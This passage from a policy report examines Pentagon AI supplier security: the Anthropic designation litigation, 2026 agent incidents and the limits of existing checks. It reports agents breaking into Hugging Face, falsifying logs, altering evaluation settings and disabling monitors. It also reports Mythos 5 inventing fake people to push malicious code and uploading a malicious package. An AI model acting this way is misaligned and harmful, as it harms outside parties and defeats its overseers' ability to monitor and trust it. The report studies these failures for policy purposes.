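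Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion. A vendor's due diligence report from late February contained no evidence of the risks the memo described. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company due process by acting before giving it a hearing.

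This is strong evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic posed no risk, because officials can reach a defensible conclusion for bad reasons. Lin did not need to decide whether Anthropic posed a risk, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

### The September ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some sympathy for the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government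 wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The main dispute was over the words "otherwise manipulate", which follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. Anthropic argued that the whole definition assumes ill intent, but the majority held that it does not, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. To manipulate a product means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a function means "to decline to grant or allow" it, so an official needs to look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

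The majority then applied this to Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, so it controls the product's design in a way that denies users some functions. Those refusals had stopped government users more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The D.C. Circuit considered this ample support for finding a risk.

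The judges also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. The judges held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and in 2018 wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". But the court grouped together two kinds of restriction that worked differently. Claude's trained refusals are part of the model, whereas the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were only contractual promises that the software did not enforce on military networks. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Pentagon's classified users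 did not have.

A refusal is also one of the easier faults to find, because testers can ask a model to do the job and see whether it declines. They cannot test for a backdoor this way if they do not know its trigger. Testers cannot try every order a commander might give, so some doubt about the model's reliability remains, but that doubt has little to do with hidden sabotage.

Henderson concluded from the same words and the law's history that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, despite Michael's efforts to describe some (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor certainly counts as a manipulator if it is willing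 and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. Their constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because they considered the same dispute and one found a punishment for speech while the other found a disagreement about a contract.

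### Open disagreement and hidden harm

A broad power to exclude suppliers is attractive because a hostile supplier hides its motives. An agency that had to prove ill intent might wait as long as the Swiss police did with Crypto AG. Under the majority's reading, officials can act on what a product does without proving its maker's motives.

But the narrower reading does not require proof of sabotage. Both statutes concern a risk that someone may do harm, and Lin asked only for an articulable reason to suspect it. An intelligence report that a foreign state secretly owned the supplier would presumably be enough, and an unexplained change to a model's weights might be too. The government had only a suspicion about Kaspersky. Against a supplier like Crypto AG, the majority's reading would let the government do little that Lin's would not.

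The ruling mainly adds to the Pentagon's power over suppliers that disagree openly, which a hostile supplier has no reason to do. A hostile supplier would accept "all lawful uses", sign the contract and deliver the model. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two limits because the company had written them down. The ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If contractors also become more careful about what they tell officials in private about their models' weaknesses, the Pentagon will know less about its suppliers.

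The wider definition also barely distinguishes AI companies from one another. The leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and each refusal denies a function as the majority defines it. Whether a company counts as a risk therefore depends mostly on whether officials object to its refusals. Officials must still find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but Lin's account of the § 3252 paperwork suggests that such findings can take little effort.

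A maker's good intentions, however, do not help a commander whose planning tool refuses an order at a bad moment. A Lawfare analysis written soon after the designation found serious legal problems with it, but accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues". Buyers normally respond to an unreliable product by choosing another, and the Pentagon could have done so without calling Anthropic a risk to national security. Its lawyers answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Given how Claude reached the military, this argument is better than any in Michael's memo, which did not mention it. Lin thought the existing rules on subcontractors could handle the problem, and the Pentagon had not explained why they could not.

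Both definitions would cover an honest company whose product a foreign agency had subverted, because the adversary or person need not be the supplier. They fit poorly if a model picked up harmful aims in training that nobody had intended, since no adversary would have subverted it and "any person" is an awkward description of the model itself. Officials might argue that the developer did "manipulate" the model, in the majority's broad sense, by arranging its training, but no court has had to consider the point.

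### Reactions and the petition for rehearing

Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeal and one, from the America First Policy Institute, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, and employees of its direct competitors OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs doesn't show who is right on the law, but people who had run the military notably opposed giving it a wider power.

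CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined one of the briefs, called the ruling a "troubling precedent" that could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercion. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might well do so, even for work that the designation does not cover. Hegseth would then get part of the ban that his lawyers admitted he had no authority to impose.

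On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse points out that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to base a prediction on.

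In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary March order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless a higher court steps in, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under § 4713, even though Lin has found the Pentagon's § 3252 designation and the president's order to other agencies unlawful.

### Removing Claude

Civilian agencies removed Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, the Department of Homeland Security blocked it at the firewall, and the Treasury had removed all Anthropic models from its systems by the end of the first week of March. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, only a week after Lin's preliminary order. For most staff, Claude had been one of several services that an administrator could switch on or off.

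Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered removal "as soon as practical". The order's 180-day limit ran out at the start of September, but officials expected moving classified work to take until October, about seven months after the Pentagon's order. Lin's preliminary order may have slowed them, although the § 4713 designation remained in force throughout.

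Seven months is a long time to remove a product that had been on classified systems for less than two years, especially when the circumstances were favourable. Anthropic had offered to help. The Pentagon had its own copy of Claude, which it could keep running until a replacement was ready, and it had signed agreements with eight other companies in May. It also knew which product to look for, whereas it might not recognise a renamed open-weight model inside a contractor's tool.

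If officials believed that a hostile supplier had sabotaged its model, they could switch it off at once and lose whatever depended on it, or keep running it for months while they built a replacement without the supplier's help. They chose to keep running Claude, during an armed conflict. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months while he banned contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation. Either officials did not fully believe in the danger of sabotage, or they thought that losing Claude suddenly would be worse.

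The government did not stop working with Anthropic altogether. In April, the company announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos at around the same time, while other Pentagon offices were still working to remove Claude.

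## Incidents involving AI agents and AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering whether Anthropic was a risk to the military, AI agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations and people in two separate tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. These incidents are the closest public evidence of what happens when an honest supplier's own systems go wrong. Two other cases that year involved people rather than AI agents. Researchers got into Anthropic's business systems, and the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer.

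Nobody has reported that any of these incidents reached a military network through a purchased product. The attacks by AI agents happened in tests that lacked many of the safeguards customers get. The incidents still matter to the Pentagon because it has an agreement with OpenAI for its classified networks, and its National Security Agency has reportedly deployed an Anthropic model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

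On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public download. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called this the first publicly known case of its kind. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release.

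Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

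Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. Many agents had tasks with no solution, because some software flaws cannot be exploited in the way the test required. These agents had found a way to cheat, but expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

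Some agents refused to take part. Another agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own work records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. An honest supplier would normally rely on such records to tell a customer what its model had done.

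Between 13 and 19 July the agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, on OpenAI's own network. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later account, which says that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. For anyone buying a model, this is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because buyers rely partly on the developer's own evaluations. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

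Only OpenAI has given that assurance. The METR investigation did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's network, and its terms allowed the company to redact anything not already public. The three investigators had six days on site and too many transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Their account of the message board is detailed and in places embarrassing to OpenAI, which suggests these conditions did not stop them from reporting what they found.

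OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that observation was, so they repaired the damage and let the tests resume. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved the monitors with the incident in mind.

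OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. It isolated the research model's weights, put its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring during tests of its most capable models. It published its account on 26 August, and five days later the Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil. Security tests of ChatGPT could reveal little about activity on OpenAI's research computers.

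### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

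No court has ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. The most relevant one for a military buyer concerns disclosure. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that the company then refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas largely with published material. Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

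OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and cooperated with Bonta's office. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident and still be reluctant to hand over a list of other incidents. If a state with subpoena powers could not get that list, a Pentagon contracting officer would probably need a contract clause that explicitly requires it.

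### Mythos 5 and a public software project

The second July incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

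In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm.

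AISI accepts part of the blame. A mistake in some prompts had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the invention of fake people "a severe form of dishonesty".

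Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code, this time with simulated tools. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 replays.

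Mythos 5 responded quite differently when the researchers simply asked it about the attack. With about four of the added statements, it usually replied that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. A military tester who questions a model about its limits could therefore get all the right answers and still learn little about how the model will behave during a long job. A search for backdoors would not target this behaviour either, because nobody had planted it.

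Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the tested models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, although plenty of real programmers use them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded such reasoning when it led to a completed task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

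### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
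| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom of the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's zero is the better result, but it comes from only 300 runs, three for each scenario. By the same calculation as for the 30 clean answers in the loyalty tests, the true rate for such scenarios could still be about 1 percent, or 3 percent if the repeated runs added no information.

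GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on real systems. The attacks were still outside its instructions. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the tests took place before the model's public release, with its cyber filters off.

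Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic had found in September that extra training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two views as a disagreement, though Anthropic is also cautious about results from simulations.

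Anthropic's figures for the same models are less reassuring than AISI's. In a simulated challenge that had no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was roughly 30 percent, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests differed in design, and the gap shows how much a low rate depends on the scenario the tester chose. Neither test measures how often the models misbehave in ordinary work.

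### The connection to software supply chains

A malicious change to a public component can reach every product that includes it, as the one made to XZ Utils nearly did. That attempt took years, whereas the unsanctioned activity at AISI lasted four days at most and failed. But developers now run very many agents (OpenAI launched tens of thousands for the July test), so some attempts could succeed even if the success rate is low.

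One such attempt succeeded in a separate test, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Anthropic found that 15 outside systems installed the package, and that the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The prompt had said that there was no internet access, but a testing partner's configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody has said that any of the 15 systems belonged to a defence contractor. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and there is no evidence that the systems' ownership affected its actions.

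Anthropic disclosed this and two other break-ins by its models on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of past tests. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and during that time the company could truthfully have told any customer that it knew of no such incident.

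Better monitoring would help, but it is not certain to work. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes: OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic's tests had internet access by accident and AISI's had it on purpose. He said "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

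In AISI's case, the maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Agents can also pressure maintainers outside tests. Anthropic recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

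### Intruders and insiders

People can subvert an AI company too. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules under which it invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

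In both accounts, the researchers did not reach the models, so the case is poor evidence that an intruder could alter one. It is better evidence about Anthropic's suppliers, because the researchers got in through a product that Anthropic had bought.

In the other case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. If the charge is true, an employee was willing to spy on the company, but nobody has publicly alleged that anyone tampered with a model.

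### Code written by AI

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build their products. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing the model's work.

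No engineer can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so the company must rely more on automatic checks, some of which may also use AI. If a model had a fault that affected the code it wrote, that fault could get into the tools that train, test and monitor its successor. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The agents that changed OpenAI's evaluation settings were apparently trying to get better scores, and Anthropic thinks that misbehaviour like that of Mythos 5 is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. Most programming is ordinary use in this sense. But Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave so badly.

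Defence suppliers use the same tools, though it is much less clear how much of their code AI writes. Their trade associations told the court that some suppliers had already built work done with Claude into their products. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's networks therefore does not remove the code it has written for contractors.

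## How the checks would fare against a hostile AI supplier and a compromised one

Would today's checks reveal a fault in the model inside the headquarters' planning assistant before the assistant went onto the secret network? The maker could have made the model harmful on purpose, or an intruder or employee could have altered it without an honest maker's knowledge. The model could also have picked up a harmful tendency in training that nobody planned, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done.

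Nobody has published a trial of these checks against a hostile or compromised AI supplier, so the ratings below are judgements based on what each check examines and what auditors, courts and researchers have found about it. The ratings apply when officials carry out the checks as written, which they do not always do.

| Check and what it was built to catch | Hostile supplier | Honest supplier, subverted by people | Honest supplier, model gone wrong by itself |
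|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance and ownership review: foreign control, unreliable executives | Fair if a foreign state is behind the company, poor otherwise | Poor: the company's answers are true | None: there is no person to investigate |
| CMMC: careless handling of government information | None: a hostile company can guard files well | Some prevention, little detection | Little: it covers few of the computers used for training |
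| Bans and component lists: products from distrusted makers | Good against a company already named, none against an unsuspected one | Little beforehand, but useful for finding installed copies later | The same |
| Authorisation and testing: openings for intruders, poor performance | Good against crude sabotage, poor against hidden behaviour | The same, because testers examine the same weights | Fair if the tests are long and involve tools, poor if they consist of prompts |

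The ownership review works best against a foreign government because money and control leave records. Officials have much less evidence if the danger is an American chief executive who wants a model to serve private interests, or an engineer who prepares training data and never sees classified information.

CMMC would help an honest company somewhat, because the access limits and activity records that protect technical drawings also hinder intruders. But the research computers on which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access were probably outside CMMC's scope.

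A component list is more useful after someone discovers a subverted model than before. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used model, agencies with good lists could find every copy within days, while others would have to ask each contractor. The lists would not have helped agencies detect the backdoor earlier, because a subverted model has the same name and version number as a sound one.

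Testing is the only check that directly examines the model's behaviour. It should expose a model that is bad at planning. Behaviour triggered by a condition unknown to the testers is much harder to find, as the experiments with secret loyalties showed. Unplanned misbehaviour may be the easiest of the three faults to catch, since nobody has chosen a rare condition for it. However, it may take a long exercise with working tools to reveal it, as it did with Mythos 5, whereas the Pentagon tests described in Anthropic's court case relied on prompts.

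### The argument that the checks are enough

A defender of the present system can accept most of the table and still argue that a bad model would do little damage. The secret network has no open route to the internet, so the maker cannot send the model instructions or collect what it has read. The weights do not change after delivery. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new version without the maker's supervision, and the staff who run the system hold clearances. If officials become suspicious, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets them exclude the supplier without proving its motives.

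Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one. If each of the four had only a 30 percent chance of catching a particular harmful model, and they worked independently, all four would miss it about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Few companies would accept a three in four chance of exposure when they could lose their other customers as well as their military contract, and their executives could go to prison.

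Competition gives some further protection. Banerjee and Aarne criticise current defences, but they suggest buying from several developers so that staff still have sound models if an attacker compromises one company. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act. The order was mainly about speed, but it also makes the military less dependent on any one company.

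The record so far favors the defender. Claude was available for secret work from late 2024, and there is no public report that it or any other purchased model has harmed a military network.

### The argument that they are not

Critics can answer that these safeguards mostly deal with other problems. Isolation keeps outsiders away from the model, but the model is already inside with the data. An agent can act on that data without any link to its maker. A model that never changes keeps whatever fault it had on arrival. Clearances cover the people who operate the system, but not necessarily those who trained it. The eight companies approved for classified networks do not all make models, and those that do may have trained them on some of the same web pages.

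The arithmetic also depends on the checks being independent, which they are not. The ownership review, CMMC and the component list all draw on the supplier's account of itself, and even the authorising official reads a security plan that the supplier helped to write. If that account is wrong, whether through deceit or honest error, several checks fail together. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the chance of missing the model would rise from 24 percent back to 70 percent.

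Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests insufficient for national security and describe every main line of defence as "significantly underdeveloped". They are asking the government to pay for more research, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. But the auditing experiments and the final report of the intelligence agencies' programme on backdoors support their assessment. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has halved its central testing office and wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

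The critics are more convincing about detection, and the defenders are more convincing about damage, at least while a model can only give advice. An officer can stop a bad draft, but not an order that an agent has already sent. The present checks are therefore tolerable for models that only advise but inadequate for agents. Military staff have already built hundreds of thousands of agents on unclassified networks, and officials plan to bring more of the leading models to secret networks.

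### Ordinary security lapses

Many of the people who defend military suppliers' networks worry more about everyday failures than about either kind of bad supplier. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) ranks eight risks by likelihood and impact. The paper grew out of a presentation by JR Williamson, who chairs the alliance and heads information security at the defence contractor Leidos. It rates three risks as critical:

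- connecting AI agents to tools, which turns a wrong answer into a wrong action
- unreliable answers that people trust too readily, especially under time pressure
- leaks of sensitive data, for example when a model assembles unclassified facts into a picture that ought to be secret

Data poisoning and dependence on outside suppliers come one grade lower.

The public record fits this ranking well. The Army's command prototype kept no record of what users did, Microsoft's escorts entered commands they could not understand, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that went wrong. In each case the people responsible could have fixed the problem with existing methods, without new ways of detecting backdoors.

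Still, the ranking is one industry body's opinion, and it includes no data on how often each problem occurs. Someone eventually notices a leak or a wrong answer, but a well-hidden fault in a model might never appear in any statistics. For about half a century, for example, Crypto AG's customers would have ranked their rigged cipher machines low on a list of dangers.

Narrow permissions, good records and live monitoring limit the harm from a careless user, a stolen password or a subverted model, so the ranking of these threats hardly matters for much of the practical work. An armed force short of money should start with these measures. The defenses don't overlap completely, though, because protecting passwords won't repair model weights that somebody altered before delivery.

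### Rules that Congress has already ordered

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1513 is the first general attempt to write security rules for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. It requires the department to develop a framework covering risks such as insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and then to apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. The department must do this by amending its procurement regulations "or take other similar action", which gives it considerable discretion.

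The framework is mainly a remedy for compromised suppliers. It would extend security rules to the places where a model is made, which CMMC largely leaves out. A hostile supplier could follow every rule and still train the model it wanted. A stricter framework would be a greater burden, and Congress told officials to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Hegseth seems to have chosen speed in his January strategy, before officials began weighing the two. The framework is also supposed to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

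Officials had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as something to watch for, and no finished version has publicly appeared since. Contractors have no new duties until one appears.

Section 1533 of the same act deals more directly with the model. It requires a team from across the department to write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing procedures and documentation of how developers built them. This could help in all three test cases if the method includes long tests with tools and examination of the weights, but the law does not say how demanding the tests must be. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, by which time a supplier may have replaced its model several times.

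A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users in the department each year and is no longer in research or testing. The planning assistant at a single headquarters might easily have fewer users than that. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

The act also created a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the department for much more capable AI, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had met.

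### Reporting bills

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, would require the largest AI contractors to disclose who has access to their model weights, report problems within 72 hours or seven days, and certify their information every 90 days. Vincent reports that the defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Banks presents the bill as a way to stop insider threats, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

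Disclosing who can access the weights is the most valuable of these duties, because it can help even if the company hasn't noticed a problem. Counterintelligence officials could compare the names with what they already know, and might recognise someone an honest employer had no reason to suspect. The 90-day certificate would do little to stop a hostile supplier, though a false one could help prosecutors afterwards.

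The seven days start when the company discovers that an issue is material. A company that was as slow as OpenAI to recognise the significance of what its agents were doing could therefore miss the danger for weeks without breaking the rule.

The $100 million threshold limits the burden to companies that can bear it. The four agreements of 2025 had ceilings of up to $200 million each, so the leading model makers would probably be covered. A small firm that builds a planning tool on a free open-weight model would not be, and neither would a company that sells training data to a model maker. It is less clear whether the threshold would cover a model maker that supplies the military through a prime contractor, as Anthropic first did. For the companies covered, the burden would mainly be staff time. The government would also have to guard its list of people with access to the weights, since foreign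 intelligence services would want it.

Gillibrand had introduced a wider bill in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It has no dollar threshold, and the defence secretary would decide which models were important enough to be covered. Its list of events that contractors must report is far more detailed, and includes poisoned training data, backdoors, tampering with a company's evaluations, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by a model, and a model's attempts to steal its own weights. Of all the proposals, it best fits the case of a model that goes wrong by itself.

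The June bill would also require an official at under secretary level or above to approve high-consequence uses in writing. Before that, the department would need realistic tests, fallback procedures, records of what the system did and continuous monitoring. These steps would limit damage whatever the cause of the fault, though they would also slow deployment. The bill's mandatory list of high-consequence uses covers nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and some domestic analysis. An assistant that plans the movement of supplies would be covered only if the secretary added it.

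The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons, which makes it much harder to pass. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists no cosponsors.

Parts of these bills may instead become law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a provision in that act under which AI contractors would report potential insider threats. Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a milder version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which offers AI contractors explicitly voluntary guidance on vetting staff and controlling access. The guidance would cost almost nothing and would probably most help companies that already want to improve.

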